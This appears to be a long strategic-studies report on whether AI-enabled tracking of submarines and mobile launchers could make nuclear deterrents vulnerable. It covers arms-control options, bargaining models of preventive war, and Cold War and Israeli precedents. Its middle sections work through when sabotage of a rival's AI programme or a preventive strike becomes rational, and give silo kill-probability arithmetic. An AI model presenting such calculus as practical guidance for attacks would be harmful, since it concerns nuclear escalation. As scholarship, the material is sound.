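China's recent changes fit this pattern best. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports American estimates that China has a little over 600 warheads and may have 1,000 in operation by 2030, which would require adding about 70 a year. In December 2024 China launched several long-range missiles in quick succession, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China could fire many silo missiles rapidly. The Pentagon also thinks China is making progress towards launch on warning, also called "early warning counterstrike".

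Asia Times probably overstates how ready China's missiles are in peacetime when it calls the result a "hair-trigger" posture. A missile cannot be launched within minutes of a warning if its warhead is in storage. China appears to have built much of what launch on warning requires without yet keeping most of its force ready for it.

The best direct evidence about China's motives is a government policy paper from November 2025. In it, the government accuses the United States of strengthening its "war-fighting capabilities" and deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and attack. It also lists China's improvements, including early warning, faster response, survivability and the ability to penetrate missile defences. These are sensible responses to a fear of counterforce attacks and missile defence. But blaming a rival is convenient for any government that is building weapons, and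 the paper does not acknowledge or explain the scale of the build-up.

China appears to want low-yield warheads for other reasons. The Pentagon says China wants them so that it can strike military targets, control escalation and deter non-nuclear attacks. Erickson (2025), a specialist on China's armed forces, says the build-up gives China more flexible options at many levels of a conflict. Low-yield warheads do little to help a force survive a first strike, so the fear of American attack explains them less well than it explains the silos and warning systems. AI may have added to that fear, but the silo programme was under way by 2020, and the policy paper's complaints are about American weapons and missile defences.

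Russia's new weapons have a clearer link to missile defence. Russia tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a long range a week before it tested the Poseidon torpedo, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025). Burevestnik could in principle fly around missile defences, and Poseidon would travel beneath them. Neither has much advantage over ordinary missiles if the defences are weak, so their designs suggest that Russia worries about stronger ones.

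The timing of the tests suggests political motives as well. Cyprus Mail's *Russia tests nuclear capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says* (2025) links the tests to Trump's tougher stance towards Russia. In RUSI's *Putin's 'unbeatable' nuclear-powered missile has several serious drawbacks* (2025), Sidharth Kaushal said Russia might use Burevestnik as a bargaining chip in arms talks. AI is unlikely to have prompted Poseidon's development, since the weapon became public in 2015.

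### What an agreement could limit

A lagging state would benefit most from limits on whatever threatens its hidden forces, but such limits are often hard to verify. For example, two states could agree to keep their attack submarines out of each other's bastions. Good attack submarines are very hard to hear, though, so the state with weaker sonar would have more trouble detecting violations, even though it would need the agreement more.

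Satellites are easier to count. A cap on radar satellites could lengthen the gaps in coverage and give launcher crews more time to move unseen. But armies also want these satellites for tracking tanks and ships. Fetter and Sankaran point out that governments use satellites to monitor arms agreements as well as to plan attacks. A state that blinded its rival's satellites to protect its launchers would also make any limit on those launchers harder to verify.

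Pimpale also suggests capping missile interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Interceptors in orbit are probably the better candidate for a cap, because a shield would need so many that a rival could hardly miss them. Computing power is much harder to police. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are often so similar that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, such as separate hardware. Such standards would help inspectors tell military systems from civilian ones, but would not limit how well the military systems tracked submarines.

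Another proposal would set up keep-out zones around important satellites in high orbits. The zones would help protect the satellites that warn of attack, though they would not stop anyone from tracking missiles. Each side could see if the other's spacecraft came too close. Since both sides rely on warning satellites, this is easier to negotiate than a limit that mostly helps one of them.

### Arms control and the US-China dialogue in 2026

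New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian deployed nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. China has long argued that those two should cut their arsenals first. It could keep building for many years under equal caps at the American level, but would have to stop under caps at its present level.

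Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration sets no limits on weapons or sensors. EconoTimes' *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) notes that no one announced a timetable or a way to verify an agreement.

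The United States and China have separate talks on AI. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

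In an interview after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both countries kept this promise, neither would let an AI order nuclear retaliation by itself. They could still launch on warning, which keeps a human in charge but may give that person only minutes to decide. They could also use AI to search for submarines and launchers. In the same interview, Bessent said American AI laboratories needed to keep their lead over China.

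### Why a leading state might sign

Pimpale doubts that a leading state would accept limits that benefit only its rival. He argues that traditional arms treaties worked only when both sides made similar sacrifices. A state with better sensors would give up more by limiting them, and it might value the leverage of being able to threaten a disarming strike even if it never intended to carry one out. A lagging state could try to make the sacrifices more equal by building weapons it is willing to trade away, as Kaushal thinks Russia may be doing with Burevestnik. But building them adds to the arms race that the treaty is supposed to stop.

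The leading state, however, also benefits if its rival feels secure. Horowitz (2026, *Texas National Security Review*) tentatively concludes that states with more confidence in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. If a frightened rival adopts launch on warning or a dead hand, an accidental launch would probably be aimed at the leading state's cities. In the false-alarm example, greater haste raised the risk over 20 years from 4 to 19 per cent. An American lead in sonar or satellites would not reduce that risk.

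How convincing this is depends on what the leading state would give up. If Fearon is right that nobody could test a disarming strike well enough to trust it, the leading state would lose little by limiting the systems needed for one. It might also be unsure of staying ahead, and the limits would then protect its own submarines later. But a government that believes in damage limitation may prefer to keep these systems, and American support for Golden Dome suggests that this view is still popular in Washington.

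## When does fear of future weakness make war rational?

If the leading state refuses to limit its tracking systems and the lagging state has little faith in its own countermeasures, the lagging state's leaders may consider fighting before the balance shifts. Political scientists study this choice with bargaining models, which treat war as a destructive way to settle a dispute. Two states that fight over a province, for example, destroy part of it. Both would usually do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division that the war would produce, so anyone who calls a war rational has to explain why the states could not reach that agreement.

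### The commitment problem

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains preventive war as the result of a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its later strength. Here the rising state is the one leading in AI, and the declining state is the one lagging behind. The leading state might avoid an attack by promising to respect the present balance forever. But once it could destroy the lagging state's submarines and launchers, it would be tempted to demand more, and no court or world government could stop it. The lagging state foresees this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

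In Fearon's model, war can be rational without hatred or misunderstanding. Both states know each other's strength and aims, and both want to avoid the damage war does. The lagging state may choose war even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, when its rival could use the ability to disarm it as leverage in every dispute over territory or trade.

Fearon points out that a rising state may therefore gain by giving up some of its new strength, if it can do so reliably. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure its rivals if it had far more powerful AI than they did. A promise is believable if the state making it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, but the gains from dominating a rival might exceed any ordinary loss, such as a damaged reputation. A government's aims can also change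 once it has overwhelming power, so even an honest promise may not reassure anyone.

### A simple model

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 each year, such as influence over a disputed region. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. The lagging state wins with probability p if it fights this year and p − Δ if it fights from next year on. War does it damage equal to c a year, spread over all later years. The discount factor δ is how much it values next year's prize relative to this year's.

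Fighting now is worth p − c a year on average. To keep the peace, the leading state can offer at most the whole prize this year. From next year on it demands as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves the lagging state p − Δ − c, or nothing if that number is negative. The lagging state fights if

p − c > (1 − δ) + δ × max(0, p − Δ − c)

The table compares a low-cost war with a high-cost one when p is 0.5, Δ is 0.2 and δ is 0.9. A cost of 0.1 a year is equivalent to losing one year's prize once, and a cost of 0.6 a year is equivalent to losing six years' prizes.

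| | Cheap war (c = 0.1) | Costly war (c = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fighting now | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Value of the best peace | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Rational choice | Fight | Keep the peace |

With these values, the lagging state fights only if c is below 0.4. In a nuclear war, c would be far higher. So while the leading state can still retaliate, all-out war is worse for the lagging state than any later bargain over the prize, even one that gives it nothing.

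This result depends on the zero in the formula, which means that the leading state can take no more than the whole prize. Fearon's condition for war leaves out that limit. Without it, peace in the costly case would be worth −0.17, and the lagging state would fight. The limit is reasonable for a dispute over a region, but less reasonable if the lagging state's leaders expect their rival to occupy the country or overthrow them. In the costly case, they would fight if they expected the later peace to be worth less than about −0.22 a year, which is worse than the war itself. To justify a nuclear war, they would have to believe that the later peace would be worse than nuclear war, as a leader who cared more about staying in power than about the country might.

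Whether war is rational when it destroys little also depends on which state can dictate terms after the shift in power. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a similar model but lets the declining state make the later offers, so it keeps whatever the two states save by not fighting. If war destroys 20 per cent of the prize, fighting is again worth 0.40, but peace is worth about 0.50, so the state does not fight. It would fight only if its chance of winning fell by more than about 0.33, or if war destroyed less than about 11 per cent of the prize. A state whose deterrent was exposed would probably be in a poor position to dictate terms, so Fearon's version is the better guide to its fears.

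Neither model directly represents the loss of a deterrent. Both measure power by the chance of winning a war, but a state that can no longer retaliate loses bargaining strength mainly because a war would do its rival much less damage. The models can include this loss only as a larger Δ.

### Sudden and gradual shifts

Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states together save by not fighting. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In the cheap case, the lagging state's chance of winning falls by 0.2 in a single year. If it fell by 0.02 a year for ten years instead, peace could be worth up to 0.44 to that state in the first year, compared with 0.40 for war. The leading state would need to give up only 58 per cent of that year's prize to avoid war.

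By this reasoning, a satellite network that improves slowly over a decade is less dangerous than the sudden exposure Lieber and Press warned about. The lagging state might react just because it expects such a breakthrough.

In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy added that a rapid shift in power is worrying because it leaves a state less time to arm, find allies or come to terms with its rival. He also thinks leaders use the speed of the shift to judge how far it will go, because they cannot see where it will end.

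Powell shows that preemptive war has the same structure. A state that bargains instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which immediately shifts power toward the opponent. Suppose each state has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40 per cent chance if the other does. If war would destroy less than about a sixth of the prize, patient states cannot sustain any peaceful division of it.

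### The cost of staying safe

War can also look attractive when the military balance is steady, because keeping it that way costs money every year. According to Powell, if neither of two patient states gains by attacking first, at least one prefers war when it would permanently destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they spend on arms. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of staying far enough ahead of the Soviet Union would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

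A lagging state could face a similar expense if it had to keep buying decoys, silos and quieter submarines to offset a rival's cheaper AI-designed sensors. Nuclear war would still destroy far more than any arms race costs, so the lagging state would have a stronger reason to look for cheaper ways to end the race.

### Sabotage and other limited attacks

A state loses much less from sabotage than from war, so sabotage can be rational when war is not. Suppose the lagging state gets 50% of the prize each year in peace now and expects to get 30% after the shift in power. If it can delay the shift by three years by sabotaging its rival's AI programme, the delay is worth about half of one year's prize, assuming an annual discount factor of 0.9.

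The sabotage might also start a war. If the losses from that war would equal six years' prizes, as in the costly case, sabotage is worthwhile as long as the risk of war is below about 10 per cent. If they would equal 100 years' prizes, the limit is about 0.5 per cent. Both figures assume that the sabotage always works and costs nothing itself, so the real limits would be lower. A government considering sabotage against a nuclear-armed rival would need to be very sure it could control the consequences, but would have little evidence to judge by.

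How long a strike would delay the rival matters just as much. Levy argues that a limited strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. Destroying a data centre, for instance, would achieve little if the rival had copies of its models and spare computing power elsewhere.

### Doubts about the shift and the rival

The model assumes that the lagging state is certain the shift will come. Suppose instead that the state gives the shift a probability q, and that it keeps its present bargaining strength if the shift doesn't come. In the cheap case, the best peace is worth 0.46 − 0.18q. This is more than the 0.40 from war when q is below one third, so a government that put the chance of the shift at 30 per cent would still be right to wait.

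Patell and Guest list three things that America's rivals might doubt: whether AI can give any state a decisive advantage, whether the United States will acquire one, and whether it would use it to threaten their survival. If leaders think the first is 70 per cent likely, and each of the others is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the combined probability is 34 per cent. That is barely enough to make war rational in the case where war would bring low losses. At 60 per cent each, the combined probability is only 22 per cent.

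In Fearon's model, any state in the lead would use its strength to bargain harder, so its intentions are not in doubt. Real leaders judge particular rivals, and Levy expects preventive war to be more likely when a long rivalry or an unresolved territorial dispute makes them think the other side will exploit its advantage. By that standard, a Chinese government would have more reason to fear an American lead in submarine tracking than Britain or France would.

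### Restoring the balance

A lagging state may also expect to recover, for example because it is building quieter submarines. In the case where war losses are low, it keeps the peace if the window of vulnerability lasts three years or less and fights if it lasts four or more. Levy likewise expects states to respond more often to a shift they think is permanent than to one they think is temporary. Decoys and new submarines therefore do more than protect warheads, because even a late improvement can make waiting the better choice.

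A recovery can frighten the leading state, however. If the new submarines will end its advantage, it may want to use that advantage before they enter service. Levy observes in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that two rivals can have preventive motives at the same time, either because one of them misjudges the military trend or because they measure power differently.

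States can also look for allies or try to revive their economies. Levy suspected in 1987 that great powers are reluctant to rely on allies for long, because alliances change with governments. An ally can still help deter a future attack. The presence of a third power can also discourage war, since a war between China and the United States, for instance, would leave both weaker relative to Russia. Levy therefore expects preventive war to be less likely when there are several great powers than when there are only two.

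### How leaders weigh losses and time

Leaders may take risks that are irrational under the model. Levy's 1987 article cites experiments in which people usually chose a gamble over a certain loss, even though the gamble's average loss was larger, typically by 20 to 30 per cent. Leaders who take a secure deterrent for granted would see its erosion as a loss, so they might gamble on war to prevent it. The experiments are weak evidence about nuclear decisions, because no participant had to decide whether to risk a country's destruction.

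Impatience weakens the case for war. In the cheap case, war is rational only if the state values next year's prize at more than 75 per cent of this year's. A leader who expects to leave office soon may value it less than that, and Levy notes that elected leaders face the political consequences of a war but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought it very unlike politicians to gamble everything on a speculative gain in the distant future.

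Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, whereas leaders of declining authoritarian states had preferred to start one. Levy thinks the claim about democracies is too strong but finds it plausible that they are more constrained. Constraints on democracies offer little reassurance about China, Russia or North Korea, whose leaders do not face competitive elections and can expect that they will themselves face the consequences of waiting.

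### Why states often leave windows unused

Fearon credits Stephen Van Evera's 1984 doctoral thesis with the most developed earlier treatment of commitment in preventive war. Van Evera linked such wars to the belief that attackers have the advantage. If attacking is easier than defending, a small change in the balance of forces can decide who would win, so leaders have more to fear from decline and more reason to attack before it happens. Levy cautions that this advantage matters most when the two sides are nearly equal, which is also when he thinks the preventive motive is weakest.

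Hidden nuclear forces fit Van Evera's argument unusually well. Attacking offers no advantage while submarines and launchers stay hidden, but it could offer a large one if they became easy to find. Until that happens, however, the lagging state also has reason to hold back, because it cannot destroy the leading state's hidden forces either and may never have had a window for a successful attack.

In a 1984 article, Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states "jump through" windows of opportunity and found they often do not. A temporary military advantage may make leaders think they could win, but it does not give them a political reason to fight. Levy thinks Lebow's cases say more about states that were ahead than about states that feared falling behind. Lebow's evidence is therefore more useful for predicting whether the leading state would use a new tracking advantage than for predicting whether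 the lagging state would attack to prevent one.

Levy describes the lagging state's preventive motive as one cause of war among several, and in 2011 he could think of no war that it alone had been enough to cause. Fearon similarly suggests that the motive makes leaders more willing to risk war in a dispute that has other causes. Fear of losing a deterrent in the 2030s might therefore make a government less willing to back down over Taiwan or Ukraine, even if it would never start a war over AI alone.

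Nuclear weapons strengthen the case for restraint. Levy cites Richard Betts's estimate from the 1980s that the likelihood of preventive war had been close to zero for most of the nuclear age, while that of preemptive war had been considerably higher. Burdette and Demelash also consider preventive war over AI unlikely in absolute terms in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

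### Waiting without a deadline

A state that expects its window of vulnerability to open in 2033 loses little by waiting in 2027. If its chance of winning stays the same until then, the leading state has to keep offering it at least as much as war would give it. A rational government would therefore not attack before 2032, and by then it might have learned that the rival's sensors worked less well than expected or that its own decoys worked.

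That logic assumes the government can recognise the last safe year, which would be hard if the threat came from secret software. If its experts thought the window could open at any time between 2030 and 2036, a government already inclined to attack might do so before 2030. One inclined to wait could spend money on finding out more, which would cost less than war and also help it choose countermeasures.

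The extra years also give the lagging state time to train sabotage teams, build up its air defences and prepare the public, all of which would lower the expected cost of acting. In the model, cutting this cost, c, from 0.5 to 0.3 makes an irrational war rational. To cut the cost of nuclear retaliation that far, the state would have to destroy or intercept almost all of the leading state's missiles, which a lagging state is especially unlikely to manage, so preparation is much more likely to make a limited attack look rational.

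Waiting is safer while a state still has time to correct its decline, but waiting can also use up that time. Levy argued in 1987 that the less time a state has left to do so, the more its situation resembles preemption and the stronger its incentive to strike. A government that spent 2027 to 2032 on decoys that failed in trials would then have fewer alternatives, a better-prepared plan of attack and perhaps only months to decide whether to strike.

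## What have states done when they feared such a window?

Several nuclear-armed states have feared that a rival was about to make their deterrents vulnerable, and none has yet attacked to prevent it. Instead, they hid their forces better, built new ones, spied and negotiated. Most of these responses took five to ten years. Governments have bombed nuclear programmes to stop a future threat, but only in countries without nuclear weapons.

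### Soviet submarines and the American listening network

The Soviet Union is the closest precedent for a state falling behind in AI, because a rival with better sensors and computers learned to follow its missile submarines. The Yankee class, which began deploying in 1968, had missiles that could not reach the United States from Soviet waters, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach their Atlantic patrol area. The trip took 11 to 13 days, according to a history by Russian specialists quoted in *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* (Rule, 2013).

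The United States had laid lines of microphones across this route, in a network called SOSUS. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) explains that SOSUS used the deep layer of the sea that traps sound. Sound travels faster in the water above and below this layer, so it keeps bending back into the layer and can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. The microphones showed roughly where a submarine was, and an aircraft or attack submarine then went to find it.

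In *The Third Battle*, a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, Owen Coté reports that the network had 22 shore stations by 1974. Some American submarines followed a Yankee for its whole patrol. If they lost it, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find it again. An account from the Submarine Force Museum describes how USS Batfish intercepted a Yankee in the Norwegian Sea in March 1978, after Norwegian intelligence and American satellites had given warning of its departure. The Soviet navy made this easier by sending Yankees out on a strict schedule.

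Soviet leaders had evidence from spies of how exposed these submarines were. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, ran a spy ring for the Soviet Union for about 18 years, until 1985. DOSITS's *The Cold War*, a page on an educational website about underwater sound, says the ring helped the Soviet Union learn how well SOSUS worked. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Walker and an accomplice had access to assessments of American tactics against Soviet submarines. The Soviet leaders' fear was therefore accurate, and they had better evidence for it than a state worried about a rival's secret AI would probably have.

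The first countermeasures were cheap but did not work well. Submarines hid beside noisy merchant ships, slowed down near the microphones and changed course to check for pursuers. The navy tried escorting Yankees with attack submarines, but the escorts were louder and gave the Yankees away.

The lasting Soviet solution was a missile with a range of about 4,000 miles. The Delta-class submarines that carried it entered service in the early 1970s and could threaten the United States from bastions in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. These waters are too shallow to have the deep layer that carried sound so far. The move to the bastions took much of the 1970s, as new submarines replaced old ones. Fear of SOSUS was probably not the only reason for it, since work on the missile had begun in the mid-1960s, before Walker started spying.

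Moving closer to home did not make the submarines completely safe. Long and Green describe how American attack submarines could still pick up a Delta as it left port, while surveillance ships towed long rows of microphones near the defended waters. But these vessels now had to operate close to Soviet bases.

The United States also misunderstood the Soviet navy's plans. CIMSEC's *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines* describes how the Soviet navy planned to keep many of its attack submarines at home in a war to defend its missile submarines. For nearly 30 years, American naval intelligence expected the attack submarines to go after Atlantic shipping instead, as German submarines had. A rival can therefore mistake a lagging state's defensive preparations for preparations to attack, even when it follows that state's submarines closely.

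Long and Green do not claim that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises their research but notes that they often rely on words such as "likely" and "could have", partly because much of the evidence is still secret. The Soviet Union also had about 1,400 land-based missiles, so losing its submarines would not have ended its ability to retaliate. Soviet restraint is therefore weak evidence about how a state would behave if it feared losing its whole deterrent.

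### The American window of vulnerability

The United States also feared for its silo-based missiles in the late 1970s. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, warned in articles published from 1976 that the Soviet Union was gaining a dangerous nuclear advantage. By the end of the decade, analysts often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles with as few as 210 of its own.

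The surviving American forces, mostly on submarines and bombers, could still have destroyed more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy. The pessimists answered that a president would not dare to use them, because the United States would have lost the only missiles accurate enough to hit Soviet silos. If it attacked Soviet cities instead, the Soviet Union could destroy American cities with its remaining missiles. The pessimists expected the danger to last from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived in the mid-to-late 1980s.

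Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked this fear against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Soviet leadership on the arms industry. The Americans had counted Soviet missiles correctly but greatly overestimated their accuracy. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of the warheads land. American intelligence put the CEP of the improved missiles that the Soviet Union began testing in 1977 at 220–280 metres, while Soviet planners put it at 350–400 metres.

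A common approximation shows why this difference mattered. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance R, its chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at is

K = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Suppose R is 300 metres, which is realistic for the larger Soviet warheads. With a CEP of 250 metres, one warhead has a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and two have an 86 per cent chance. With a CEP of 400 metres, the chances are 32 and 54 per cent. If the Soviets aimed two warheads at each of 1,000 American silos, about 460 silos would survive at the larger CEP, compared with about 140 at the smaller, even if every missile worked.

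In 1981 American intelligence estimated that a Soviet attack could already destroy 75–80 per cent of American missile silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that level in 1991, and concludes that the window of vulnerability never existed.

The Americans misjudged Soviet intentions too. Team B, a panel of outside experts that reviewed the intelligence in 1976, helped persuade officials that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The main evidence was the size and steady growth of the Soviet missile programme. Analysts projected that it would have about 10,000 land-based warheads by 1988, but Soviet plans called for 6,200–6,500. Podvig finds that the programme owed much to the inertia of the arms industry and was meant mainly for retaliation. Podvig's documents come mostly from one official's collection, but they match what retired Soviet officers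 told American interviewers after the Cold War.

The United States responded by developing the MX, a large, accurate land-based missile, and the Trident II, a new submarine missile. The fear also helped build support for the missile defence programme that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. The fear did not lead to an attack on the Soviet Union, and neither Nitze nor Team B had proposed one.

A commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, settled the argument in April 1983, about seven years after Nitze's first article. It judged a disarming Soviet attack virtually impossible, largely because silos, bombers and submarines would be hard to destroy at the same time. It recommended putting the MX missile in existing silos, the same kind whose apparent vulnerability had caused the alarm. The commission did not need to know exactly how accurate Soviet missiles were, because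 it considered what would survive across the whole force. American intelligence only corrected its estimate of the typical miss distance for one of the main Soviet missiles in 1985, from about 220 to about 390 metres.

### Soviet fear of a surprise attack, 1981–83

The weapons that the United States built to close its imaginary window made Soviet silo-based missiles, which were already vulnerable, easier to destroy. In 1979 about 40 per cent of Soviet silos were so weak that a nuclear explosion some distance away could have wrecked them. Podvig estimates that about 300 of the 1,398 missiles in silos would have survived an American first strike. That was still a large force, but the number that could survive was falling as American missiles became more accurate.

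The United States was also preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. From there, the missiles could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them or cut their communications before they could order retaliation. In 1981, the Soviet intelligence service (the KGB) began Operation RYAN, a major effort to detect preparations for such an attack, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. The operation was named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

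Under RYAN, Moscow told KGB officers abroad to look for signs such as lights burning late in defence ministries and unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said later that his colleagues in London did not believe the alarming reports they sent, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. The reports then seemed to confirm Moscow's fears.

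The KGB also tried to measure the Soviet Union's decline. A 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a KGB computer model that rated Soviet power relative to that of the United States, which was set at 100. A score of 60 counted as safe and 40 as dangerously weak, and by 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45. The scores looked precise, but they could not show whether the United States intended to attack.

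No evidence has emerged that it did. The Soviet Union was right that its silos were becoming more vulnerable but wrong about American plans. The fear peaked in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert but did not strike first. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise was cover for an attack.

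The Soviet Union's longer-term responses took years to complete. The programme for the truck-mounted Topol missile began in 1977, the missile entered service in 1985, and by 1990 there were 288 of them. Satellites that could detect American launches began limited operation in 1978 and full service in 1982. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, the "dead hand" system, whose missiles would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders if normal communications failed. According to Podvig's figures, these missiles were in silos from 1984. By most accounts, a crew in a bunker still had to approve the launch.

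The United States began working on ways to attack the Topol almost at once. Long and Green report that in July 1985 Reagan ordered an urgent programme to make it possible to destroy at least 50–75 per cent of mobile missiles. Intelligence agencies intercepted radio messages between missile units and their headquarters to learn where the units deployed. The air force found ways to retarget ten silo-based missiles in under 12 minutes. An expensive stealth drone meant to follow launchers in real time was still unfinished when the Cold War ended.

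Negotiation helped as well. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes how the Soviet Union tried to use arms talks to restrain Reagan's build-up by defining stability as the vulnerability of both sides. A treaty signed in 1987, six years after RYAN began, eliminated the Pershing II missiles. Inspectors could count the missiles and watch their destruction.

### Preventive attacks that governments considered

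American officials discussed preventive war after the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) shows that the idea had more support than historians had assumed, particularly in the air force. The "wasting asset" was the American nuclear advantage, which would shrink as the Soviet arsenal grew. NSC 68, a major policy paper from 1950, warned that the Soviet Union might have 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to seriously damage the United States. In a public speech in August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested starting a war to secure peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech.

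NSC 68 itself rejected a preventive attack. It argued that bombing would probably not force the Soviet Union to surrender and that most Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Some military planners raised the idea again in 1954, before the Soviet Union could build many hydrogen bombs, but President Eisenhower approved a policy that ruled it out. The Soviet Union did gain the ability to devastate the United States, as feared, but never used it to attack.

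Trachtenberg also finds that the changing balance influenced American decisions without leading to preventive war. Officials were cautious about expanding the Korean War in late 1950 and 1951, when they felt weak. After a rapid military build-up, they became more willing to threaten escalation.

The United States next considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would take action against it or accept American action, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. In 1964 a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one a month later.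 William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

Five years later, the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. China by then had perhaps a few dozen nuclear weapons and could probably have hit some cities in the eastern Soviet Union. Its leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert, but the Soviet Union never attacked. China also agreed to border talks, so the hint may have been meant to frighten it into negotiating.

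### Preventive attacks that governments made

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it began operating. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and did not retaliate directly against Israel. The raid destroyed the reactor, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined weapons programme.

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret with North Korean help. Long and Green cite reports that Israel interfered electronically with Syria's air defences. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not strike back. The denial made war easier to avoid, because admitting the loss would have put Syria under pressure to respond.

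Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June by bombing three nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. Inspectors then lost track of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The campaign evidently did not end Israeli and American fear of an Iranian bomb, and the two countries attacked Iran again, on a larger scale, from 28 February 2026. Iran again retaliated with missiles and drones.

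### The pattern and its limits

The table compares these cases by whether the feared state could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

| Fearful state and target | Period | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Did the fearful state use force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union | 1949–54 | Yes, with a small but growing force | No |
| United States, China | 1963–64 | No | No |
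| Soviet Union, China | 1969 | Yes, with a small force | Border fighting, but no strike on nuclear sites |
| Soviet Union, United States (submarine tracking) | Late 1960s–1980s | Yes | No |
| United States, Soviet Union (silos) | 1976–83 | Yes | No |
| Soviet Union, United States (surprise attack) | 1981–83 | Yes | No |
| Israel, Iraq | 1981 | No | Yes |
| Israel, Syria | 2007 | No | Yes |
| Israel and United States, Iran | 2025–26 | No | Yes |

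Governments attacked in three of the four cases where the target had no nuclear weapons, and in none of the five where it had them. The Soviet hints of an attack on China in 1969 suggest that even a small arsenal makes an attack less attractive, though it may not prevent threats. The American decision not to attack China in 1964 shows that governments do not always attack a target that lacks nuclear weapons.

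If the three attacks had fallen at random among the nine cases, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance that all three hit unarmed targets. But the cases are not a random sample. Israel took part in all three attacks, and the Soviet Union and the United States account for most of the peaceful cases. The attackers were also trying to stop another state from getting nuclear weapons, whereas a lagging state would be trying to protect its own deterrent.

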